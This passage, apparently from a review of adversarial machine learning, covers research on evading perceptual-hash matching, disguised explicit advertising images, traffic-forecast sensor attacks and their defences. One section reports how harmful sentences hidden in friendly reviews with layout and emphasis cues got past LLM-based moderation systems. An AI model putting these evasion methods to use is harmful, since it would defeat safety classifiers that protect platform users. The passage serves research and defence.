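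Jain and colleagues studied an attacker who has a picture from the database and wants to send it undetected. They assume that the attacker knows the threshold and can compute the hash of any picture, which is realistic if the software runs on the attacker's own phone. The attacker doesn't need to know how the algorithm works. The attacker tries slightly different versions of the picture, measures how far each one moves the hash, and continues in the most promising direction until the distance exceeds the threshold.

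The researchers used 100,000 harmless photographs from ImageNet to stand in for the illegal database. In each of ten runs, they attacked 1,000 of these against five algorithms, at four thresholds each. Every attack succeeded except those on one picture under aHash, the simplest of the algorithms. A perceptual hash has to change gradually as an image is edited so that it can recognise altered copies, and an attacker can use that gradual change to see whether each small alteration is helping.

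The changes were modest but often larger than those that fool a classifier. At the loosest thresholds, 73.3% of pictures could escape PDQ with a root-mean-square change of no more than 0.10 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 25 brightness steps out of 255, and about fifteen times the distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed against AlexNet. Jain and colleagues call such changes imperceptible, though they add that PDQ seemed to need the most visible ones. Slight graininess would hardly matter to someone sharing illegal material.

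Adding the hash of one altered copy of a picture to the database would usually not catch the next altered copy. When researchers attacked each of 100 pictures 50 times from different random starting points, the hashes of each picture's altered copies differed from one another by roughly as much as the matching threshold. Dolhansky and Ferrer recommended hiding the algorithm after they showed that an attacker with full knowledge of it can give one picture the same hash as another, which could make the system flag an innocent picture. But the algorithm is difficult to keep secret once the software is on users' phones.

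The results apply less directly to a platform that checks pictures on its own servers, because the attacker sees only whether a post stays up, and repeated failures may draw attention. If the platform uses a published algorithm such as PDQ, the attacker could still test images offline but would have to guess the match threshold.

### What a looser threshold costs

An operator can make evasion harder by raising the threshold, since the attacker then has to change the hash more, but this also produces more false matches. To estimate how many, Jain and colleagues checked 500,000 ImageNet photographs that were not in the database and scaled the results to 4.5 billion pictures a day, the number WhatsApp users shared in 2017. The table gives their estimates for PDQ.

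| Threshold, out of 256 bits | Pictures wrongly flagged per day | Share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 5 million | 0.1% |
| 70 | about 7 million | 0.2% |
| 85 | about 135 million | 3% |
| 90 | about 1.6 billion | 36% |

The sudden rise occurs because the system compares each new picture with 100,000 stored hashes and flags it if any of them is close enough. If every bit of a hash were an independent coin toss, the hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 of their 256 bits, and the chance that they differ in 90 or fewer would be roughly one in a million. Over 100,000 comparisons, the chance of at least one accidental match rises to about 11%. The measured share is higher still because the hashes of real photographs are more alike than random ones.

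The same model predicts almost no accidental matches at a threshold of 30, yet the measured rate was 0.1%. Jain and colleagues assume that no two ImageNet photographs look alike. If the collection contains near-duplicates, those matches were correct and the lower figures in the table are too high. Four of the five algorithms gave the same estimate of about 5 million at their strictest setting, as expected if they were all finding the same duplicates. This doubt hardly affects the estimate of 1.6 billion. Even at the threshold used for that estimate, the attack on PDQ worked on every picture.

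Apple's proposed system would act only after several matches from one person, which protects users against the occasional false match. Jain and colleagues modelled this with an offender who sends 1,000 pictures, 100 of them illegal and altered, and an ordinary user who sends 1,000 innocent ones. The system was about as likely to flag a given number of pictures from either person. An altered picture is no more likely to match than a random photograph, so counting matches no longer distinguishes offenders from ordinary users.

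Longer hashes might reduce false matches and so allow a looser threshold. They would also hold more information about the picture, which weakens the privacy argument for using a hash.

### What evaders do in practice

Yuan and colleagues looked for altered explicit photographs that people had posted in advertisements for pornography, gambling and other illicit products. In 2018 they collected about four million images from two Chinese platforms that ban explicit content, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo.

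Such an advertiser has to include a contact, such as a web address or a QR code, and leave some of the explicit content clear enough to interest the viewer. Their search tool therefore looked for text or a code, located the people in the picture, and checked each person separately, so that distortion elsewhere mattered less. It kept only images that at least one of four established detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, had missed. In a test on 500 labelled images, 91% of the images it reported were correct, and it found 85% of those it should have reported.

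The search produced 4,353 images with obvious alterations. Of these, 48.9% had noise, 34.8% had covered-up areas, 24.9% were rotated and 19.0% were blurred. Changes of colour, added textures and transparent overlays were rarer. Many advertisers combined methods, and 816 images had at least three. All four detectors missed 35.6% of the images, and the best detector, Yahoo's, caught 39.7%. These rates understate how well the detectors work, because an image that all four caught would not have been counted.

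Yuan and colleagues then searched the collection for nearly invisible changes of the kind that researchers study, and found none. To test their search tool, they made 200 such images to fool Yahoo's detector. The detector missed all 200, but the search tool found 196. If advertisers had been posting such images on the two platforms, the search would probably have found some.

Research on other kinds of attack supports the same conclusion. Apruzzese and colleagues, who brought together researchers from industry and universities, called their paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients to design an adversarial input. On network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on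 ML-NIDS* (2026) also cites them for the lack of concrete evidence that any attacker has used gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that someone trying to hide malware might use automated trial and error instead of gradients.

The scale of the advertising helps to explain why advertisers use methods as simple as noise and blur. One campaign on Baidu Tieba used 1,325 images, of which 1,238 were variants of a single picture, and 251 accounts posted another image a total of 4,171 times. An advertiser on that scale can tolerate losing many posts, and adding noise or blur takes no knowledge of the detector. An optimised perturbation would keep the picture sharper, but these customers evidently accept poor quality.

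This evidence has gaps because investigators find only the evasions that somebody notices, and nearly invisible ones are the hardest to notice. The image study also covers only two platforms in one country in 2018. Yuan and colleagues found only six similar images among 80,000 from Twitter, and suggest that strict Chinese censorship gives advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures. Evading moderation may take less skill now. Bethany and colleagues assume that abusers would use openly available attack software, and one capable programmer could build such software into an app that others use without understanding it.

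Laboratory attacks on unsafe-image detectors show what is possible more than what platforms usually face. A test with noise, stickers, blur and rotation would be closer to known abuse than one with a fixed perturbation budget. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* takes this approach, testing 33 existing models on simulated drastic alterations, such as overlaid pictures and patterns, which it describes as a more common threat than small bounded perturbations.

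Hash matching may be different because its designers expected resizing, recolouring, cropping and watermarks, and earlier studies found the algorithms robust to these edits. Someone trying to evade a hash therefore has more reason to use a computed change. Jain and colleagues show that such a change would work, but not whether anyone is using one.

### Why people and models read text differently

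Readers see the shapes of letters and their position on the screen, but a language model receives a sequence of numbers. Computers store each character as a code, and a program called a tokenizer groups the codes into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. The model learns what a token means from the tokens that appear around it in the training data.

Some letters, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", look identical but have different codes. If someone replaces the Latin letter with the Cyrillic one in "payment", a reader sees no difference, but the tokenizer no longer matches the word and may split it into pieces that rarely appeared together in the model's training data. A misspelling such as "paymnet" has a similar effect, and people can still read it with little trouble because they recognise the overall word and expect it from the context.

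Layout creates a second difference. In an acrostic, the first letters of successive lines spell a word. Someone who looks down the left edge of the page sees the word at once, while a program that reads line by line receives its letters separately, with other text in between. Readers also use colour and highlighting to decide which words belong together, but these may not reach the model if the platform passes on only the characters.

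The advertisers whom Yuan and colleagues studied already exploited this gap. In more than 200 images, they replaced a sensitive word with a sound-alike, an emoji or slang, such as "penguin" for the messaging service QQ, whose logo is a penguin. They also altered QR codes. A common open-source scanner could not read 595 of the 1,430 codes in the images, but those 595 still worked in WeChat, which the advertisers' customers were likely to use.

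### Harmful messages inside harmless reviews

In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) tested how far an attacker could use layout and emphasis to get past current text moderation. They placed short sentences containing hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm or insults inside friendly reviews of things such as hotels, films and restaurants, and used visual cues to make the harmful words stand out to a reader. They assumed an attacker who has an ordinary user account and sees only whether the moderation system accepts a text.

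The researchers recruited 370 participants to find out what people could read. In the first round, 120 people compared pairs of texts and said in which one the harmful message was easier to recognise. This narrowed 108 combinations of cues to 21. In the second round, 250 people read texts made with those 21 and typed out any harmful words they found. The researchers checked the answers by hand, since some people claimed to have seen a message and then copied out part of the harmless review. After this check, recognition averaged 80%, ranging from 72% to 92% depending on the cues.

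They then ran the texts through thirteen moderation systems from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Enkrypt AI. Some are dedicated moderation tools and others are general language models asked to judge a text. The table shows seven of the thirteen. Each range covers the five kinds of harm, and the altered texts used the cues that 92% of participants could read.

| System | Harmful sentences detected, unaltered | Detected after one attempt at hiding them |
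|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 75–98% | 0% |
| Omni-moderation (OpenAI) | 78–97% | 0–3% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 89–100% | 2–4% |
| Comprehend (Amazon) | 78–97% | 0–5% |
| Perspective API (Google) | 62–94% | 1–6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 92–100% | 7–12% |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | 61–89% | 12–17% |

Yang and colleagues report that, with three attempts per message, detection was below 1% across the systems they evaluated. At least 86% of people could read the cues used. Four smaller, older toxicity classifiers, tested separately, did somewhat better. They caught 60–69% of the unaltered sentences at the usual threshold and 12–16% after three attempts.

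Older attacks that change characters or words were much less effective. Three of them got past GPT-4o only 8–10% of the time and past Perspective API about a third of the time. Perspective API would have missed some of those sentences anyway, since it missed 6–38% of the unaltered sentences, depending on the kind of harm. Current systems seem to handle misspellings and look-alike letters fairly well but have more trouble with the arrangement of a whole text.

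Much of the attack's success depends on mixing a few harmful words with many friendly ones. When the researchers added harmful words to a friendly review without visual cues, about 70% of the texts got past Perspective API. Adding the most effective cues raised this to 99%. The cues matter at least as much for the reader, who might overlook the message without them.

The study may overstate the threat to real platforms. Participants knew they were looking for harmful language, so they probably read more carefully than someone scrolling through comments. They weren't just guessing, though, since other groups given the same warning but only harmless texts reported harm about 3% of the time. The tests also used the companies' programming interfaces and downloadable models, whereas a live platform can consider an account's history, limit repeated attempts or send a strange-looking post to a human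 moderator.

Another limitation is that GPT-4o and the Gemini models in the study are no longer their makers' newest, and a stronger model may be better at reassembling a scattered sentence. Yang and colleagues had not told the companies about the problem before submitting the paper, so they tested the systems before any specific fix. They expect the weakness to persist in any system that receives only the characters while people see the finished page.

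### Making text moderation see what readers see

Some of the simplest fixes are not enough. A platform can strip out colour and formatting, which also removes those cues for readers. But Yang and colleagues found that one arrangement using only capital letters for emphasis remained readable to about 80% of people. Changing the score at which a system flags a text gave little protection and made the system less accurate on ordinary posts. Instructing a language model to watch for hidden messages was also unreliable, because the result depended on the wording and did not carry over well to other arrangements.

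Some researchers recommend changing the model itself. Adversarial training on altered texts can help smaller classifiers. For larger systems, they argue that developers need to build in rules about how people use spacing, position and emphasis, because a set of examples will not cover every arrangement. A platform that rents moderation from another company usually can't make these changes and has to wait for the supplier to make them.

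A moderation system could also take a screenshot of each post and give it to a model that can read images. This would restore the cues that are lost when software extracts the text. However, it would require more computation for every post, and attackers could target the image classifier, which would have the weaknesses that Bethany and colleagues measured.

When most people can recognise a message, platforms can also make better use of reader reports. Once a report is confirmed, the platform can remove the post, use it as a training example, and ban the account. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that Yuan and colleagues had linked to altered images, while 399 of the 472 on Sina Weibo were still active. Reports come too late for the first people who see a post, which matters most when the post threatens one of them.

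## Traffic forecasts misled by a few altered sensors

Drivers can't check a traffic forecast when they receive it, because they see the predicted speed without the sensor readings behind it, and the true speed becomes known only later. An attacker can change every pixel in an image file, but altering all of a city's traffic data is harder because it comes from hundreds of separate devices. Research on forecasting has therefore concentrated on how much damage an attacker can do by altering a small share of those devices.

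### How a graph forecaster mixes readings

A typical forecaster uses the last 12 readings from every sensor, taken five minutes apart, to predict the next 12. A slowdown at one point often reaches the traffic behind it a few minutes later, so readings from neighbouring sensors help predict a sensor's next reading. A **graph neural network** uses this relationship. Each sensor is a node in a graph, and links join sensors whose traffic is likely to be related.

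Lin, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting*, describe a common way to set the links. The strength of the link between sensors *i* and *j* depends on the road distance *d* between them:

$$A_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{r^2}\right)$$

Here *r* is a distance the engineers choose. If *r* is 1 km, two sensors 0.5 km apart have a link of strength 0.78, and two 2 km apart have a link of strength 0.02. Engineers drop links below a chosen strength, so the second pair would probably have no link.

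The network then uses two kinds of layer. A temporal convolution works on one sensor at a time. It slides a short row of learned weights along the sensor's history, which picks out patterns such as a steady loss of speed. A graph convolution then mixes each sensor's result with those of its neighbours:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\hat{A}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\big)$$

The table *H* has one row of values per sensor, and *l* is the layer number. *Â* contains the link strengths, including a link from each sensor to itself, scaled for the number of links each sensor has. *W* contains the learned weights, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

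This example shows how the mixing affects a false reading. Three sensors line a road where all traffic moves at 60 mph, and an attacker lowers the middle reading to 42. Without *W* and σ, which we omit for simplicity, the layer replaces each reading with the plain average of that reading and its neighbours'.

| | First sensor | Middle sensor | Last sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 60 | 60 | 60 |
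| Reported speed | 60 | 42 | 60 |
| After one layer | (60 + 42) / 2 = 51 | (60 + 42 + 60) / 3 = 54 | (42 + 60) / 2 = 51 |

One false reading has changed all three values. The two unaltered sensors are now 9 mph too low and the altered one is 6 mph too low, because the middle sensor's average includes two correct readings and each end sensor's includes only one. A fourth sensor added to the line, also at 60, would still show 60 after one layer. After a second layer it would show 57, because its neighbour's value would have fallen to 54 after the first. A trained network may give a sensor's own history more or less weight than this average does, but the error still spreads from neighbour to neighbour.

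### An attack that uses only queries

*Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that exploits this spreading. In a **diffusion attack**, the attacker alters the readings of a limited set of sensors, but not the links, to worsen forecasts across the whole network. Earlier attacks on graph networks had usually altered many nodes to mislead the model about one.

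The attack is black-box, and its aim is to lower the predicted speeds so that the forecast shows a jam that does not exist. Zhu and colleagues measure success by the influence φ, the change in the forecast at each sensor compared with the original forecast. They do not compare it with the true speed, because an attacker cannot know the future. The problem is then

$$\max_{U,\,z}\; \sum_i \phi_i(U) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\varepsilon^- z_i x_i \le u_i \le \varepsilon^+ z_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i b_i z_i \le B$$

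where *x*ᵢ is the history of readings at sensor *i* and *u*ᵢ the change to it. The switch *z*ᵢ is 1 if the attacker alters the sensor and 0 otherwise. Each sensor has a cost *b*ᵢ, and *B* is the total the attacker can spend.

Without access to the network's weights, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from the network's outputs. Zhu and colleagues use simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). The attacker picks +1 or −1 at random for every reading, shifts all the readings a small distance *c* in those directions, and gets a forecast. The attacker then shifts the original readings the same distance the opposite way and gets another. To estimate the gradient for each reading, the attacker subtracts the second result from the first and divides by 2*c* times the +1 or −1 picked for that reading.

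Suppose there are two readings, and the influence grows at a rate of 3 with the first and 1 with the second. If the random signs are the same, both estimates are 4. If the signs differ, the estimates are 2 and −2. Each pair is wrong, but the two pairs average to the true rates of 3 and 1. The errors therefore tend to cancel over many steps, and the method needs only two forecasts per step, however many readings there are.

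Zhu and colleagues ran the attack for 30,000 steps, which required about 60,000 forecasts. A public service that updated its forecast every five minutes would need about 208 days to return that many, and by then the traffic the attacker was targeting would have passed. The attack is realistic only if the attacker has a copy of the forecaster or can send it made-up inputs at high speed.

The attacker must also decide which sensors to alter. A network with hundreds of sensors has too many combinations to check, so Zhu and colleagues run SPSA briefly with changes to all the sensors, estimate each one's influence, and divide it by the sensor's cost. They then pick the sensors with the highest ratios until the budget runs out. This works best when the chosen sensors are far apart, because their effects then do not overlap. The scoring step requires queries in which every sensor's readings are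 altered, which is another reason to doubt that the attack would work on a live system.

### How far a false reading can reach

Zhu and colleagues proved that in a network with *L* graph layers, an altered sensor can affect forecasts at most *L* links away.

The proof follows the change through the layers. The first layer multiplies the readings by *Â*, so the change at any sensor afterwards is at most a weighted sum of the changes at that sensor and its neighbours, multiplied by a constant that depends on the learned weights. The function σ cannot make the difference larger. Each further layer repeats the process, which gives

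$$\phi_i(U) \le M\,W^{L}\, \big\| \hat{A}^{L}_{i\cdot}\, |U| \big\|_2^2$$

In this bound, *M* and *W* are constants that limit how much the final step and the learned weights can magnify a change. The important term is the *L*-th power of *Â*. Its entry for sensors *i* and *h* adds up all the routes from *h* to *i* that take *L* steps, where a step may stay in place. If *h* is more than *L* links away from *i*, no such route exists, so the entry is zero.

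According to Zhu and colleagues, most graph-based forecasters have at most three such layers. When the researchers altered a single sensor, this mainly affected that sensor and others one or two links away. An attacker who wants to disrupt forecasts for a whole city therefore has to spread the altered sensors across it.

The limit is a number of links in the model, which may not match distance on the road. Lin and colleagues add a component to their forecaster that compares every pair of stations, including distant ones with similar surroundings. The proof gives no protection with this component, because a false reading can reach any other station in one step.

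### Results for Los Angeles and Hong Kong

Zhu and colleagues tested three graph-based forecasting models on a week of speeds from 207 detectors in Los Angeles and a month of speeds from 179 roads in Hong Kong. The models forecast only the next five minutes. The attacker could alter any set of sensors whose link counts added up to no more than 50. The table shows how far the attack moved the average forecast, and how far the forecast moved when sensors were chosen at random under the same limit.

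| City (average speed) | Model | Chosen sensors | Random sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (58 km/h) | T-GCN | 4.4 km/h | 1.3 km/h |
| | ST-GCN | 5.5 km/h | 1.1 km/h |
| | A3T-GCN | 12.7 km/h | 1.9 km/h |
| Hong Kong (45 km/h) | T-GCN | 12.2 km/h | 8.7 km/h |
| | ST-GCN | 23.3 km/h | 14.6 km/h |
| | A3T-GCN | 32.9 km/h | 20.4 km/h |

The Hong Kong forecasts changed much more than the Los Angeles ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because Hong Kong's traffic changes more sharply during the day, but the limit on the attack, which is counted in links, offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. A sensor has 14 links on average in the Los Angeles graph and 2 in the Hong Kong one, so a limit of 50 links lets an attacker alter about four average sensors in Los Angeles and 25 in Hong Kong. With that many sensors, even random choices achieved 60–70% of the full effect.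 The number of links is also a doubtful measure of how hard a device is to tamper with, which depends more on its age, location and software.

A3T-GCN was the most vulnerable model in both cities. It uses attention, a mechanism that learns which parts of the data to emphasise. Zhu and colleagues think attention strengthens the connections along which an error spreads. They advise operators to choose simpler models where the loss of accuracy is acceptable.

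They also tested a simple defence called dropout, which hides a random part of the data during training so that the model depends less on any one input. Dropout reduced the damage in three of six cases for the query-based attack, and in all six for a version that picked sensors by their position in the graph. But it sometimes made the model much less accurate under ordinary conditions. In Los Angeles, it cut the attack's effect on A3T-GCN from 12.7 to 3.1 km/h but lowered the model's ordinary accuracy from 89% to 73%. Randomly removing links during training increased the damage in some cases. With this defence, the attack shifted A3T-GCN's forecasts for Hong Kong by 92 km/h on average, about twice the city's average speed.

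An attacker who knows the graph can rank sensors by PageRank, a measure of importance based on links, and skip the scoring queries. This worked about as well as the full method in Hong Kong, but less well in Los Angeles. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping the graph private and updating the model often, so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. They also suggest identifying the most influential sensors in advance and guarding them.

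### Choosing sensors without knowing the future

A gradient attack on an image classifier starts from the correct label. For a traffic forecast, the correct answer is the speed in the next hour, which is not yet known when the attacker has to act. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) presents an attack that does not need it. In the paper's main setting, called grey-box, the attacker has the trained forecaster and sees the readings but lacks the future speeds. Since nobody has those speeds in advance, this is close to the strongest attacker that could exist in practice.

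The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker estimates the latest readings from earlier ones, because the newest data may not be available in time.
2. The attacker runs the forecaster and uses its own output, plus a little random noise, as a stand-in for the future. With a squared-error loss the noise is essential. Without it the forecast would match its target exactly, and the gradient would be zero.
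3. The attacker designs a trial perturbation with PGD, the multi-step attack used on images, and computes how strongly the loss responds to each sensor's readings. This response is the sensor's **saliency**. The attacker keeps the 10% of sensors with the highest values.
4. The attacker runs PGD again and changes only the chosen sensors.

Each round of the last step is an ordinary PGD step with a filter *S* added:

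$$X^{(i)} = \text{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(X^{(i-1)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla L \cdot S)\big)$$

The filter keeps the chosen sensors and sets the others to zero, and "clip" is the projection. Liu and colleagues scaled speeds to between 0 and 1, set ε to 0.5 and took five steps of 0.1, so a reading whose gradient keeps the same sign ends exactly at the limit.

The set of salient sensors can change from one moment to the next, so an attacker who alters about 32 sensors at a time in a network of 325 may need access to many more over a day.

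Liu and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the damage. If *Z* and *Z*′ are the network's outputs before and after the attack, then

$$\|Z - Z'\|_2^2 \le (\lambda\beta C)^{2L}\, \varepsilon^2\, \eta$$

Here η is the number of altered sensors, *C* is the largest number of links at any sensor, and *L* is the number of layers. The constants λ and β cap the size of the learned weights and the steepness of σ, respectively. Doubling the number of altered sensors doubles the limit, and doubling the allowed change quadruples it.

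The formula shows which quantities matter, but its limit is too loose to reassure an operator. For a network with three layers and at most 14 links per sensor, with λβ set to 1 and 20 sensors altered by 0.5, the limit is about 38 million. If all speeds lie between 0 and 1, the forecasts for 207 sensors at one moment cannot differ by more than 207 in total, so the limit does not exclude any possible change in the forecasts.

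### What the attack did to the error

The main test used five months of traffic speeds from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area and a forecaster called GraphWaveNet. For forecasts an hour ahead, altering 10% of the sensors raised the mean absolute error across the whole network from 1.975 to 6.13 mph. For forecasts five minutes ahead, the error rose from 0.95 to 3.95 mph.

In the white-box test, the attacker also knew the true future speeds. In the black-box test, the attacker designed the changes using a different forecaster, STAWNET, as a surrogate and relied on them also working against the target model. The appendices to *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (2022) also cover three other forecasters. The table gives the MAE in mph. Every attack altered a tenth of the sensors.

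| Data and forecaster | Attacker's knowledge | No attack | Random sensors | Salient sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area, GraphWaveNet | White-box | 2.03 | 6.15 | 6.47 |
| Bay Area, GraphWaveNet | Grey-box | 1.98 | 5.90 | 6.13 |
| Bay Area, GraphWaveNet | Black-box | 1.98 | 4.24 | 4.56 |
| Bay Area, ASTGCN | Grey-box | 2.36 | 5.23 | 5.26 |
| Bay Area, STGCN | Grey-box | 2.83 | 5.79 | 9.34 |
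| Bay Area, MTGNN | Grey-box | 2.15 | 5.47 | 14.96 |
| Los Angeles, GraphWaveNet | Grey-box | 6.35 | 7.89 | 7.72 |

For GraphWaveNet in the Bay Area, altering random sensors produces roughly 90% of the rise in error that altering the salient ones does, so an attacker who cannot choose which sensors to alter would do almost as well as one who can. How the attacker designs the changes matters more. Ordinary PGD, which assumes every sensor can be altered, raised the error to only 4.60 mph when applied to the salient sensors.

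How much the choice of sensors matters depends on the forecasting model. Compared with altering sensors at random, choosing them nearly tripled the error of MTGNN but made almost no difference to ASTGCN. MTGNN learns the links between sensors instead of taking them from a map, but GraphWaveNet can do the same, so learned links alone do not explain the difference. An operator would have to test the model in use.

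Keeping the target model's weights secret limited the damage somewhat. The black-box attack, made without access to those weights, added 2.6 mph to the error, a little over half of what the white-box attack added. This still more than doubled the error.

The attacks were much less effective on the Los Angeles data. The best one, a variant of PGD that carries some of its earlier direction into each new step, raised the error by 25%, from 6.35 to 7.94 mph. It moved the forecasts by 2.9 mph on average, nearly twice the increase in error. Because the forecaster was already often wrong, some of these changes must have moved its forecasts closer to the true speed, which limited the increase in error.

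Liu and colleagues summarise their main result as a "67.8% performance degradation", which is easy to misread. It suggests that the error grew by about two-thirds, but they divided the rise by the error under attack:

$$\frac{6.13 - 1.975}{6.13} = 67.8\%$$

Dividing by the original error gives a rise of 211%, so the error more than tripled. The paper's method divides by the error after the attack, so its result can never reach 100%, however bad the forecast becomes. The black-box result of 56.7% likewise means that the error grew to 2.3 times its original size. The abstract presents 67.8% as the maximum across several models, although the paper's method gives 86% for the attack on MTGNN.

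### Why the changes are not imperceptible

Liu and colleagues say that their limit on changes to each reading keeps them imperceptible to people. The limit is 50% of the range of speeds, whereas the usual limit for images, 8/255, is about 3% of the range from black to white. If speeds range from 0 to 70 mph, the attacker could report 30 mph on a road where traffic is moving at 65.

Zhu and colleagues allow even larger changes in one direction. A reading may rise by half or fall to zero, so a sensor on a road where traffic moves at 58 km/h may report any speed from 0 to 87 km/h.

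Such changes can be plausible, since traffic does sometimes stop, but neither attack requires the false readings to form a believable sequence. The attacker can lower one reading and raise the next, or show a standstill between two sensors that report free-flowing traffic. A simple comparison with neighbouring sensors might catch many of these changes. Zhang argues that a limit borrowed from images is wrong for sensors, because an attacker who controls a device can report any value the hardware permits.

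The attacks are therefore best understood as attacks on unmonitored data. Real services accept some false data, as an artist showed when he made Google Maps display a traffic jam by using a handcart full of phones. Zhu and colleagues also describe people with a motive to falsify data, such as ride-hailing drivers who might report false speeds together so that the company's software sends them more orders. But those drivers would want to change the forecast for particular roads, while both attacks are designed to disturb forecasts across the whole network.

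### Training forecasters on altered readings

Liu and colleagues also tested adversarial training on the Bay Area data. They trained one model on readings altered at random sensors and another on readings altered at the salient ones. They trained a third on a random mixture of clean and altered data, a method they call Mixup. They then used white-box knowledge to attack each model, altering a random tenth of the sensors.

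| Training | MAE, no attack | MAE, random sensors altered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.03 mph | 6.15 mph |
| Mixup | 2.31 mph | 2.75 mph |
| Adversarial, random sensors | 2.12 mph | 2.54 mph |
| Adversarial, salient sensors | 2.09 mph | 2.47 mph |

Training on the salient sensors removed about 90% of the damage and raised the error on unaltered data by only 3%, a far better trade-off than image classifiers get. One possible reason is that most of the forecaster's input is unaltered. If nine-tenths of the sensors report true speeds, a model can learn to rely on them when one reading disagrees with the rest.

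The table of defences has no results for attacks through salient sensors, which had done the most damage to the undefended model. Liu and colleagues report results for the trained models only when the attack came through random sensors or sensors chosen by their position in the graph.

In a follow-up study, *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023) doubled the share of altered sensors to 20%. An undefended model's error in the Bay Area rose from 1.78 to 6.42 mph when random sensors were altered and to 7.82 mph when salient ones were. Their new training method limited the error to 2.02 and 2.09 mph, compared with 1.80 mph without an attack.

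When the researchers altered a random 80% of the sensors, training became unstable and the model generalised poorly, although they had expected that altering more sensors during training would make it more robust. Altering a different 10% each time worked better. The final method uses a second network to choose the sensors, and rewards it when its choices cause more error than those of a simpler selection rule. Because the selection keeps changing, the model can become vulnerable again to earlier attacks. To prevent this, each round of training also keeps the model's forecasts close to those it made in the previous round.

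Much simpler adversarial training did nearly as well, holding the error to 2.19 mph with random sensors and 2.20 mph with salient ones. Results varied by about 0.15 mph between runs. Most of the protection therefore comes from simply training on altered readings, and the more elaborate selection adds a little.

The new method reduces accuracy on unaltered data more for some data sets than for others. On a second Californian data set, which records the number of vehicles instead of their speed, the method cut the error under the salient-sensor attack from 106 to 28 vehicles per five minutes. But it raised the error on unaltered data by 9%, compared with 1% on the Bay Area speed data.

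In the 2023 tests, the attacker had to stay within half the range, the same limit the researchers had used in training. Both studies used attacks designed to raise the average error over the whole network. Neither tested a false slowdown that builds gradually and spreads along a single road, as a real traffic jam does.

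## Traffic forecasts misled on a single route

A false slowdown on a few miles of freeway could lengthen the predicted journey enough for a navigation service to send drivers another way, so an attacker who wants to divert traffic from one road does not need to distort the forecast for a whole city. Zhang's single-author preprint of July 2026 tests this kind of attack only on recorded data. The results therefore show how forecasting models respond to forged readings, but not whether anyone could forge them on a real road or how drivers would react.

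### Five conditions for a realistic attacker

Zhang argues that earlier studies assumed unrealistic attackers, and sets five conditions for a better test:

1. The attacker has limited knowledge of the forecaster and may have to design the false readings on a surrogate.
2. The attacker controls only a few sensors. In the tests, the target is a corridor of five connected sensors.
3. The attacker sees only part of the network and has to estimate the other readings.
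4. The goal is local, such as a wrong arrival time on one route, and the rest of the forecast should stay normal.
5. The false readings have to look like real traffic.

The fourth condition differs most from earlier work. *Alleviating Performance Disparity in Adversarial Spatiotemporal Graph Learning Under Zero-Inflated Distribution* (2025) still defines the attacker's aim as maximizing total error, with a cap on each change and on the share of sensors altered. Zhang's comparison table differs from the original papers on the first condition. It lists the attack by Zhu and colleagues as white-box, though that attack needs only queries, and the attack in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* as black-box, though its main setting is grey-box.

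Zhang's tests don't impose all five conditions at once. In one set, the attacker has no copy of the target model and sees only some of the sensors. The attacker estimates the missing readings from neighbouring sensors, designs the attack on a surrogate model with a different architecture, and relies on it transferring to the target. The attack raised the error on the corridor for every pairing of surrogate and target, though by less than a white-box attack did. When testing defences, Zhang cautiously assumes the attacker has the whole model.

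The second condition is also somewhat doubtful. To make the slowdown believable, the attacker alters the corridor's immediate neighbours as well. In a graph as dense as the Los Angeles one that Zhu and colleagues used, this could mean tampering with ten or more additional devices.

The attacker's choice of sensors matters little. Zhang compared four ways of choosing five sensors, using two forecasters and two data sets. Choosing the sensors with the most links, which requires only a map of the network, produced the largest error in three of the four cases. Choosing at random produced the largest error in the fourth. Zhang concludes that keeping the model secret offers little security. This is slightly overstated, because the attacker still needs the model or a surrogate to work out what the chosen sensors should report.

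### Why a limit on small changes suits sensors badly

A perturbation budget designed for images can allow implausible traffic readings and exclude plausible ones. The table shows two invented sequences from one sensor, assuming traffic is moving at a steady 65 mph and the budget is 5 mph.

| Reported speed (mph) | 5.00 | 5.05 | 5.10 | 5.15 | Largest change from the truth | Largest jump between readings |
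|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag | 70 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 5 | 10 |
| False jam | 61 | 57 | 53 | 49 | 16 | 4 |

The zigzag stays within the budget, although steady traffic is unlikely to produce such a pattern. The false jam far exceeds the budget but looks like the start of rush hour. A defender who prepares only for changes of up to 5 mph would miss it.

Ali, Butt and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Valid Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attack against Crowd-flow Prediction Models*, had already replaced the budget with rules that genuine data must obey. Their models predict how many people, counted by their devices, will enter and leave each square of a city grid in the next half hour. The researchers identified two rules:

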